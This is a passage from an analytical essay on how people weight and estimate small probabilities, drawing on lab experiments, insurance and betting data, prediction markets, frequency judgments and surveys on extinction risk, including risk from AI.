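Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) and concluded that his design had confused people. Three-quarters of participants had made at least one error on multiple-choice questions about how the gambles and mirrors would pay. The other quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Students, people with technical degrees and those who did well on a reasoning test also followed prospect theory more closely for gambles than for mirrors.

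On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn gives further evidence that participants were confused. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued a plainly worse prospect more highly, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even the participants who had made no errors on the questions did this more often than the full samples in those studies. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that 55% of participants failed a similar test with mirrors, valuing 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Those who passed gave valuations much closer to the true values.

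Careless answers can look like probability weighting, as Simonsohn explains. Suppose that 80% of a group value every gamble at its average payout, and the other 20% pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. (These figures are invented.) The random answers average $12.50, which pulls the group's mean towards the middle of the scale:

| Chance of winning $25 | Average payout | Group's mean valuation | Apparent decision weight |
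|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22.50 | $20.50 | 82% |
| 10% | $2.50 | $4.50 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.025 | $2.52 | 10% |

Nobody in this group weights probabilities, but a researcher looking only at the means would conclude that the group gives a 1-in-1,000 chance about a hundred times its proper weight. The median valuation is correct in every row. The same distortion can occur with any answers on a scale that has a floor, including stated probabilities, and is largest when the correct answer is close to the floor.

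In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that his critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations of the mirrors still depart significantly from the correct values in every task, in the direction of prospect theory. About three-quarters of individual deviations are in that direction. The correlation between a person's errors with mirrors and her choices over gambles is also about as strong in this group as in the full sample.

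Oprea also disputes that a wrong answer shows lasting confusion. The questions were meant to teach the rules, and participants had to correct each mistake before they could continue. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and of the kind a person would make by mistaking a mirror for a gamble or the reverse. He attributes most of the other errors to low effort. In a further post, *“Complexity” 2* (2025), Simonsohn defended the median against the charges that it is unstable and unrepresentative.

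The mean and median results are compatible. Among the participants who answered every question correctly, the typical person valued the mirrors correctly, and most of those who did not erred in the direction prospect theory predicts. Random answers would also produce errors in that direction, because a prospect worth $2.50 on a scale up to $25 has far more room above it than below. So the direction of the errors cannot show whether people were using a systematic shortcut or just not paying attention.

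Oprea may not need to separate low effort from responses to complexity, since he counts low effort as one such response. Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They agree that earlier researchers paid too little attention to low effort, but disagree about how much of it there was in the earlier studies. Simonsohn thinks we can learn little about simpler tasks from Oprea's unusually confusing one.

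Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the result towards an even split. Careless answering alone could not have produced the majorities of 72% and 83% in the 1979 problems. Simonsohn describes a new experiment of this kind by Wu, one of his co-authors. With gambles, people took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but with mirrors there was no difference. Only half the participants took the 10% gamble, so the result only partly supports the theory. Oprea, however, cites a 2023 experiment by Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over gambles and mirrors.

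These results do not settle the cause, but the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a short *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that he is not rejecting prospect theory as a description of what people choose. In a longer reply, he adds that he never claimed complexity was the only influence on choices under risk. The participants who understood the task best still overweighted small chances in the gambles, which is good evidence that confusion does not fully explain the pattern. How much of the measured overweighting comes from error is still unknown, and the share probably varies with the difficulty of the task.

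### Stakes, odds and beliefs in these experiments

Ruggeri and colleagues defend their use of imaginary money by citing studies in which people answered similarly when the money was real. This is reassuring for sums that a researcher can afford to pay. Oprea's participants, for instance, had a one-in-five chance of being paid for one of their choices, and the largest prize in the gambles that tested small chances was $25. Researchers cannot run a similar check for a loss that would kill the participants and everyone they know.

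The probabilities in these experiments are also small only by everyday standards. Oprea's lowest probability was 10%, and Rottenstreich and Hsee's was 1%. Even the 0.1% in the 1979 problems and their replication is a thousand times larger than 1 in 1,000,000.

The experiments establish less about the weight people give to a 0.1% chance than a weighting curve might suggest. Someone who chooses a 0.1% chance of 5,000 over a certain 5 shows at most that her weight is above 0.001, so it could be 0.0011 or 0.03. To narrow it down, a researcher would have to vary the certain amount until the participant was indifferent between the two options, and answers on such a scale may drift towards the middle, as Simonsohn describes.

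Most of these gambles also don't require participants to estimate the probability, which is a forecaster's main task. Oprea's participants, for example, could count the boxes. Hertwig and colleagues came closer to real forecasting by making people learn from samples, but they had set the true frequencies themselves and could compare every choice with them, which nobody can do for a forecast of extinction.

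## Insurance purchases and betting prices

People who buy insurance or bet on horses risk their own money, usually without being told the odds. Their behaviour tests whether the laboratory pattern holds in ordinary life. But it is harder to interpret than a choice between gambles, because it depends on what they believe about the risk as well as how much weight they give it.

### Insurance deductibles

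A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the customer pays, and a policy with a lower deductible costs more. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose when they first bought car and home policies from one large insurer. They used the insurer's records to estimate each household's chance of making a claim, which averaged 2.1%, 6.9% and 8.4% for the three types of cover.

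A household that pays a lot for a low deductible may overweight the risk, or it may find large losses especially painful. The researchers could separate these explanations because customers chose from more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay at most $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, which is twice what the cut saves on average. If the household treats 5% as 10%, it would pay up to another $25 to go from $500 to $250. If it weights the 5% correctly but especially dislikes large losses, it would pay only up to $18.61 for the second cut, because the loss at stake is smaller.

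The estimated weights are close to those from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula:

| Chance of a claim | Weight estimated from deductibles | 1992 formula, g = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

If the chance of a claim is 2%, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $10 on average, but a buyer who gives that chance a weight of 8.3% would value the cut at about $40.

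As the probability falls from 5% to 2%, the weights estimated from deductibles fall more slowly than the formula's. A straight line through the household estimates for 5% and 2% gives a weight of about 6% at a probability of zero. Nobody would pay that much to insure against something they thought impossible, so the true curve must fall steeply somewhere below 2%. Barseghyan and colleagues had too little data below 1% to show where.

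Deductible choices are good evidence that people pay too much, on average, to avoid small and fairly unlikely losses, but they don't show whether people overestimate the probability of a loss or overweight it. A household that believes its 2% risk is 8% and weights it correctly will choose the same deductible as one that knows the risk is 2% and weights it as 8%.

Agreement between averages is also weak evidence about individuals. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured probability weighting and other attitudes to risk in 1,730 people, who also made twelve insurance choices. The choices correlated somewhat with the measured attitudes.

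### People who pay nothing

Everyone in the deductible study had already bought insurance. In experiments that let people refuse it, some bid nothing to insure against an unlikely loss. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

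A similar split appeared in a second experiment, in which the possible loss was $40, and it persisted over 50 rounds. So the zero bids in the first experiment probably don't just mean that 4 cents is not worth thinking about. When a group is split like this, neither an average bid nor an average weighting curve describes it well.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same division with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. People's worry affected what they would pay much more than their estimate of the loss's probability did, and raising the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect.

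The risk of extinction is ambiguous too, so the effort or money someone spends on preventing extinction may reveal little about how likely they think it is.

### The threshold account

People also commonly neglect rare losses outside the laboratory. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) write in *Ignoring Disaster* that people frequently fail to insure against unlikely, very large losses even when the terms are very favourable. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, a review of the evidence, lists this uneven demand for catastrophe cover alongside a preference for low deductibles. Customers as a group therefore appear to insure too much against small losses and too unevenly against large ones.

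*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It discusses two explanations. The first is that the value function flattens as losses grow, as in prospect theory. This could explain why someone would pay less than the cover is worth, but not why she would bid zero, because she would still prefer to avoid the loss. The second is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold, which explains bids of zero.

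On the threshold account, a person's response to a risk depends on how likely she thinks it is, so she could neglect the risk one year and overweight it the next. For example, a homeowner may treat the risk of a flood as zero until a nearby town floods, and then buy more insurance than her expected losses justify, even though her own risk has not changed.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that a threshold can arise even if people maximise expected utility, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time or money. As an invented example, suppose that flood insurance would benefit a homeowner by about $15 a year on average, but finding out her risk would take her a day. She might reasonably decide not to find out. Insurers and regulators could help by making this information quicker or less expensive to get.

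This may explain why many people have no disaster insurance, but it does not explain the zero bids in McClelland and colleagues' experiments. Participants knew the odds without searching for them and had to think about the risk in every round to make a bid. Drawing attention to a small risk evidently does not make everyone take it seriously.

Researchers can measure a person's threshold directly. Wharton Risk Center's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2018) describes an experiment in which 1,041 Dutch homeowners imagined buying a €240,000 house in a flood-prone area. They said how much they would pay to insure against €60,000 of damage at each of nine probabilities. Each person's threshold was measured as the lowest probability at which they would pay anything. Even this direct measure shows what people would do about a stated risk, not what probability they would report.

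### Bets on horses

Gamblers lose a larger share of their stakes on longshots than on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) studied 6.4 million starts by horses in American races from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. At odds of exactly 100/1, a 61% loss means that the horse wins about one race in 260, but it would need to win one in 101 for its backers to break even.

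Bettors may enjoy taking risks and accept worse returns for the chance of a big win, or they may act as if long shots win more often than they do. Economists cannot tell these explanations apart using only bets on the winner, because a utility function and a weighting function can fit the prices equally well. If distorted probabilities are the whole explanation, Prelec's formula fits closely with a = 0.928. A 1% chance then gets a weight of about 1.6%, compared with 6.7% at the value of 0.65 that Prelec used for laboratory choices.

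To separate the explanations, Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first two horses in order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B at 9/1. Bettors then treat A's chance of winning as 1/5 and B's as 1/10. If A wins, B's chance of coming second is its share of the remaining probability, (1/10) ÷ (4/5), or 1/8. Someone who works through the bet in these two steps gives it a chance of 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation for B first and A second gives 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or 44/1.

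For pairs of horses like these, the average odds in the data were 39/1 and 44/1. If love of risk were the explanation, bettors should accept shorter odds on exactas, because an exacta is riskier than a bet on either horse to win. The model with distorted probabilities came closer to the actual price 58% of the time across 197,551 exactas, and 71% of the time for bets on the first three horses in order.

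Snowberg and Wolfers call the successful explanation "misperceptions", though they admit that neither of their labels is very accurate. Their equations would be the same if bettors knew the true chances but gave them distorted weights, so the results do not show that bettors hold false beliefs. The results are strong evidence against a simple taste for risk, but the test depends on bettors judging a complicated bet step by step. If they judged it as a single gamble, distorted probabilities and love of risk would predict the same prices.

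### Prices on a prediction market

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Many readers treat the price as a probability, taking 5 cents for a $1 contract to mean a 5% chance. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) tested this using more than 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. Prices were fairly good forecasts overall, but buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit on average.

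A small error in the price can produce large percentage losses on cheap contracts. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their stakes before fees, although the price is wrong by only two percentage points.

Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree with one another and their average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. This bias is modest in the middle of the scale, as they describe it, but it implies an average belief of 5.4% when the true chance is 1%, and 4.6% when it is 1 in 1,000. They fitted the model to returns in price bands ten cents wide, so it can't be used to estimate beliefs about a 1-in-1,000 event. The model also assumes that traders maximise their expected profit, so it treats any distortion of probabilities as a distortion of belief rather than an effect of decision weights.

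Not all prediction markets show the bias. Bürgi and colleagues cite research that found none on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an older exchange run by a university. The bias on Kalshi was somewhat weaker in 2025. In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan predicts that such biases will decline over time.

### Why a low price need not match a belief

Fees partly explain why traders lost money on cheap Kalshi contracts. During the period studied, Kalshi charged traders who accepted an existing offer 7% of P(1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. The fee is about a third of a cent on both a 5-cent and a 95-cent contract, which adds almost 7% to the cost of the 5-cent contract but less than 0.4% to the cost of the 95-cent one. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan uses a model to show that the price can stay at the true probability when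 both sides are charged equally, while a fee on winnings generally moves it. Fees don't explain all of the losses on Kalshi, because traders who posted offers paid no fees and still lost money on cheap contracts.

Delay matters more for distant events. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the exchange pays no interest, a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents to her today, so she will buy the contract only below 0.7 cents. To bet against the event, she has to buy the opposite contract, which is worth at most 67 cents to her. She will do this only if the original contract costs more than 33 cents. At any price between 0.7 and 33 cents she stays out, and a few enthusiastic buyers could keep the price far above the probability most people assign to the event. But delay cannot explain the losses on Kalshi,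 because Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days of trading.

The price also depends on who trades and how much they stake. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders put all their wealth into the contract they favour. In this model, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p², so a 5-cent price could reflect an average belief from 0.25% to 9.75%. Under other assumptions, the price equals the average belief. On Kalshi, total trading in the median contract was only about $9,000, which gives professional traders little reason to correct a mistaken price. Kalshi's minimum price is also 1 cent, so a contract on a one-in-a-million event must trade at no less than 10,000 times the event's probability.

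### Contracts on extinction

Suppose an exchange offered a contract that paid $1 if humanity was extinct by 2100. Even someone convinced that this would happen would have no reason to buy it, because she could never spend the winnings. A trader who bet against extinction would be paid in every future in which she could use money. Money in a savings account would be just as worthless after extinction, so the probability of extinction would not affect her choice between the two. The contract's price should therefore be close to zero whether traders put the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

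Paying the pessimist first does not solve the problem. She might take $100 now and promise to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. But if she could borrow $100 from a bank at 4%, she would owe only about $148 after ten years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. If she accepted the worse terms, it would most likely be because she could not borrow elsewhere.

People who bet on a catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population could survive to benefit from winning, but only if the exchange also survived and the money kept its value. The contract's price would therefore depend partly on how well traders expected financial institutions to withstand the disaster.

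## Experiments on judging how common rare events are

To study beliefs separately from decision weights, psychologists ask people how common something is and compare the answers with official statistics. Participants make no choices, so overweighting can't distort the results, although their answers may still differ from their beliefs.

### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often 41 causes of death killed Americans. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared the causes in pairs and said which was more likely to kill a person, and by how much. In another, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper estimated how many people each cause killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told each person one roughly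 correct figure: 40 heard that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 heard that electrocution killed 1,000.

The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by the group told about car accidents | Estimate by the group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
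| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

Both groups tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. The group told about car accidents switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, a yearly risk of about 1 in 250,000 in a country of about 205 million people. Stroke killed about 1 in 1,000 Americans each year, but this group's average answer implies a risk of about 1 in 19,000.

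The participants overestimated risks that were small compared with the others on the list, but they underestimated a 1 in 1,000 chance by a factor of about twenty, even though most people would call that chance small. The study therefore does not show that people overestimate every probability below some fixed level, and we can't infer from it whether a 5% estimate of extinction is likely to be too high or too low.

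The estimates also depended on the figure the researchers supplied. The group told about car accidents gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and its estimate for botulism was more than four times the other group's. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people start from a number they are given and don't move far enough from it.

They considered another explanation, that people avoid very large and very small numbers, and rejected it after a further experiment. When participants compared how often different words appear in English text, they did not underestimate even the largest ratios. They underestimated ratios between occupations only at 1,000 to 1, and ratios between causes of death from about 50 to 1. People see words far more often than they meet members of an occupation, and they encounter few deaths. People may therefore underestimate ratios more when they have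 less experience of the events, and nobody has any experience of human extinction.

### Dramatic deaths

Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but both groups' estimates for tornadoes were at least five times their estimates for lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues treat this as a second bias, separate from the compression. Among equally common causes of death, people give higher estimates for dramatic ones than for undramatic ones such as asthma and diabetes.

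News coverage is a plausible reason for this second bias. The researchers examined 184 issues of the local newspaper and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. The number of deaths the newspaper reported from a cause predicted the bias in the direct estimates better than any other single measure they tried.

They then tried to remove the bias by warning participants that memorable and heavily reported deaths seem more common than they are, and asking them not to be swayed by this. The warning made no consistent difference. For instance, stroke was about 102,000 times as common as botulism, but the original participants had put the ratio at 106, and those who received the warning put it at 135. Reading about this bias may therefore not be enough to remove it.

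Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that both biases also affect judgments about hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste and recombinant DNA research, and might even be stronger there. The suspicion is reasonable, but they could not test it, and their participants were not experts on any of the hazards.

### Random error

People can appear to overestimate rare events without being frightened of them or misled by the news, because random mistakes produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of a large set of hazards each have a 1% chance of causing an accident and the other half each have a 10% chance. A judge knows that these are the only two possibilities. She classifies 80% of the hazards of each kind correctly and mistakes the other 20% for the opposite kind. (The figures are invented.)

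| Hazards grouped by | Average stated chance | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of 1% | 2.8% | 1% |
| True chance of 10% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Stated chance of 1% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Stated chance of 10% | 10% | 8.2% |

She has no tendency to exaggerate, but she can only err about a 1% hazard by rating it too high. She therefore appears to overestimate small risks if her answers are grouped by the hazards' true chances, but to underestimate them if the same answers are grouped by her estimates.

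Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, found this reversal in real data. They reanalysed three earlier studies and showed that the same answers could make people look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people hold a true judgment but report it with random error.

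The reversal also occurs with causes of death. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, had 45 students in Germany estimate the number of deaths from each cause on the 1978 list. The students seemed to overestimate rare causes when the researchers predicted the estimates from the true figures, but to underestimate rare causes when the researchers predicted the true figures from the estimates.

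Someone reading a forecast knows the stated probability and wants to infer the true one. The finding that people overestimate rare events describes what people tend to say about events that are in fact rare, so it doesn't imply that a low stated probability is probably too high. In the example above, the judge's 1% answers are too low on average.

The average true chance behind a reported estimate also depends on how common each kind of hazard is. If only 1% of the hazards were of the more dangerous kind, the average true chance behind a stated 10% would be about 1.3%, and nearly all of the judge's 10% answers would be false alarms. A reader who knew the usual risk for a given kind of hazard could sensibly move a doubtful estimate towards it. Nobody knows the usual risk for threats to the whole of humanity, and people who disagree about it will adjust the same estimate in different directions.

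When the true number is close to zero, random errors are as lopsided as the careless answers about gambles were. German records showed about one case of diphtheria a year, so an estimate could be too high by hundreds but too low by only about one. The median estimate in a second group of students was 1,000.

Random error cannot explain the difference between tornadoes and lightning, because random mistakes would differ from one group to the next, and the two groups in the 1978 study made very similar errors about particular causes of death. Hertwig and colleagues also found that their two patterns were not quite mirror images, which they would have been if random error were the whole explanation. Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists originally set out to explain.

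### Where the estimates come from

Hertwig and colleagues also compared four accounts of how people arrive at such judgments:

- People count the cases they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances.
- People judge by how easily the name of a risk comes to mind, which the researchers measured by how often newspapers mentioned it and by how quickly participants recognised it.
- People keep a roughly accurate tally of how often things happen, but their estimates drift towards the average.
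- People know only the average for a whole category, such as accidents or diseases.

The researchers tested these accounts on causes of death, types of cancer and infectious diseases. The first and third did best overall. Each predicted the share of students who would choose one risk over another with a typical error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for ease of recall and 29 for categories. Paying students for accuracy made no difference.

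People can judge common risks fairly well by recalling cases from their own circle. In a pilot study, the number of cases people could recall tracked the real death figures more closely than newspaper mentions did. The researchers suggest that people misjudge risks when they rely instead on deaths they know about from the media, which Hertwig and colleagues call the "virtual circle".

Neither of the two successful accounts can explain how people judge the risk of extinction, since there are no cases to recall and no frequency to tally. People must rely on something else, perhaps arguments, analogies, fiction or other people's estimates. The study does not show how accurate the resulting estimates would be, and its participants were students judging familiar risks.

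### The log-odds model

Compression towards the middle turns up in so many tasks that a general formula for it is useful. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, compared distortions of probability and frequency in perception, action and thought, and found very similar patterns. They described them with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

reported log-odds = k × true log-odds + (1 − k) × log-odds of the crossover point

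The crossover point is the one probability that people report correctly. The number k measures how strongly reports respond to the true probability. If k is 1, every report is accurate, and if k is 0, people report the crossover point for every event. If k is between 0 and 1, reports are too high for probabilities below the crossover point and too low for those above it.

Suppose that k is 0.6, the crossover is 50% and the true probability is 1%. The log-odds of 1% are −4.60 and those of 50% are zero, so the reported log-odds are 0.6 × (−4.60), or −2.76. That corresponds to a probability of about 6%. If the crossover is 1% instead, the person reports 1% correctly, and everything else changes too:

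| True probability | Reported, crossover 50% | Reported, crossover 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

With the same k, a true risk of 5% is estimated at almost three times its actual size in one column and about half in the other. Using the formula to correct an estimate of AI risk therefore requires knowing both k and the crossover point. Both vary between tasks. For causes of death, the crossover was a yearly risk of about 1 in 250,000.

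The formula describes the distortion but doesn't identify its cause. It fits both choices between gambles and judgments of frequency, but this doesn't show that overweighting and overestimation are the same phenomenon, because random error, caution and a deliberate adjustment could all produce a similar line. A later paper from Zhang's laboratory, *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, proposes one cause. It keeps the log-odds scale but assumes that the mind can represent only a limited range of it. If so, people may have particular trouble with probabilities near the ends of the scale, where many forecasts of extinction lie.

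### The size of minority groups

The same compression may explain people's well-known tendency to overestimate the size of small groups. In two American polls, YouGov asked people what percentage of adults belonged to various groups. On average, they said that 30% were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was about 3%, and that 21% were transgender, when it was about 0.6%.

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, think that errors like these mostly have nothing to do with the particular group, though commentators usually blame prejudice or media coverage. They reanalysed surveys from 14 countries and found that people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, whatever the topic. For example, Americans underestimate the share of the population that is white or Christian, which fear of minorities does not obviously explain. Guay, Marghetis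 and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, make the same argument about American estimates of groups including Latinos, Muslims and Jews.

Landy and colleagues argue that compression can even be a sensible response to ignorance. Suppose you have met hardly any Cambodian Americans. They may be very rare, or you may just live in the wrong place to meet them. Most groups that people talk about are larger than your experience of this one suggests, so it is reasonable to guess higher. Here that would be a mistake, because the true figure is about 0.07%, but someone who adjusts like this for every group will make smaller errors overall than someone who trusts her limited experience.

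With a crossover of 50% and k = 0.25, the log-odds formula turns 3% into 29.5% and 0.6% into 21.8%, close to YouGov's average answers of 30% and 21%. With the same values, it would turn one in a million into about 3%. That last figure is not a reliable prediction, because it extrapolates from two poll results to a probability far outside their range. Some of the overestimation may also come from careless answers, as in Simonsohn's example with gambles. Still, the calculation suggests that members of the public who estimate a few per cent for something may not definitely believe it is that common.

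People may still have biases about particular topics. Weisberg reports in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* that the data contain no evidence of such biases beyond what the general model predicts. Landy and colleagues allow that they may exist, but argue that researchers should first work out how much error to expect from people who are merely unsure. By the same reasoning, a high public estimate of extinction risk is weak evidence on its own that people are unusually afraid of extinction.

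### Listing the ways an event can happen

The participants in these frequency studies were mostly students, other volunteers and poll respondents. The evidence about experts is better for a different source of inflated estimates, the way a question divides up the possibilities.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and

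judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities usually raises its total support, because the list brings to mind possibilities that people had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. In their experiments, people gave specific causes of death a higher combined probability than they gave the general category containing them.

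Suppose "humanity dies out this century" has a support of 1 and "humanity survives" has a support of 19. The judged probability of extinction is 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead lists war, disease, AI and any other cause, and each has a support of 0.5, the total support for extinction is 2. The judged probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, although the list covers the same outcomes as the original description. Listing the ways humanity might survive would lower it again.

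In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed some of the major branches, people should have moved the missing probability to the final branch, but they moved far too little of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

So a short list of causes can make an estimate too low, just as a long one can make it too high. An expert who names three routes to a catastrophe and adds a small probability for "anything else" may be leaving out much of the risk. If she sees a longer list and remembers a real danger she had forgotten, her higher estimate could well be more accurate.

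The clearest evidence that forecasters inflate probabilities comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan thought through scenarios for those countries' futures. This made many of the scenarios seem more likely. The probabilities the experts then gave for a set of outcomes, only one of which could happen, added up to well over 100%. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had better forecasting records, inflated their answers more than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness helped them take each scenario seriously, but apparently also made it hard for them to reject any.

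A reader can test for this error by checking whether someone's probabilities add up to 100%. If an expert's probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes total 150%, at least one of them must be too high. A total of 100% is less informative, because the expert may still have assigned far too much probability to the frightening outcomes.

### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues found that the answer "50%" was more common when the question was open-ended than when it showed a scale. If all of these people had thought the event was as likely as not, showing them a scale should not have changed their answers. The participants were not forecasters, and people who work with probabilities every day are less likely to use "50%"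 to mean they don't know.

A few such answers can have a large effect on the mean. If 90% of a group say that a risk is 1% and 10% say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 5.9%, while the median is still 1%. Reporting the median does not always solve the problem, because if more than half of a group has no opinion and answers 50%, the median will be 50%. Researchers do better if they let people say that they don't know, or ask those who answer 50% what they meant.

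### Multiplying the steps of a story

Dividing a question into steps can lower probability estimates, the opposite of the effect of listing ways for something to happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on those before it. Multiplying his probabilities gave about 5%. He cautioned that this method can produce too low a total, because reluctance to assign a high probability to any single step compounds when the probabilities are multiplied.

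Suppose that each of six steps has a true probability of 95%. The chance that all six happen is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A hesitant person whose answers follow the log-odds formula, with k = 0.5 and a crossover of 50%, will report about 81% for each step, and multiplying her six answers gives only 29%. Asked directly about an event with a true chance of 1%, she will report about 9%. The same pull towards 50% can therefore make her estimate too low when she multiplies steps and too high when she judges a rare event directly.

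Hesitation doesn't always lower the total. If the true probability of each step is below the crossover, hesitation raises every estimate and therefore the product. Carlsmith gave two of his six steps a probability of 40% and the other four more than 50%, so any hesitation would have raised some of his figures and lowered others, and its effect on the total is unclear. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and their risk has to be added separately.

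Breaking a question into parts can still be useful. Lichtenstein and colleagues recommended the method for estimating frequencies, citing earlier research in which people estimated a quantity more accurately after answering simpler questions about its components. It works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. They may know roughly how many car journeys Americans make, for instance, but the likelihood of each step towards an unprecedented disaster can be as hard to judge as that of the disaster itself.

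## Experiments on how questions about extinction are asked

Researchers compared people's estimates of deaths from botulism and stroke with official statistics. They can't do that for extinction, but they can ask the same people about it in two different ways. If the answers are far apart, at least one is a poor guide to what those people believe.

### The public survey and its follow-up

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research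 director, said he had at first wondered whether asking the experts had taught the institute anything, since people it found online gave such similar numbers.

The institute then surveyed the same group again with a different question. It showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After seeing these, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

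| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In log-odds, the estimate for extinction from any cause fell by 13.6. To justify a fall that large, a person would need evidence about 790,000 times as likely if humanity survives to 2100 as if it doesn't. Facts about coins, lightning and presidents don't provide such evidence. Either the respondents expressed the same belief in two very different ways, or they had no settled belief.

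The median estimate for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes: it was 40% as large in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. This weakly suggests that people may have steadier views about which dangers are larger than about how large any of them is, though the ratio of two medians need not match any individual's ratio.

### Two changes at once

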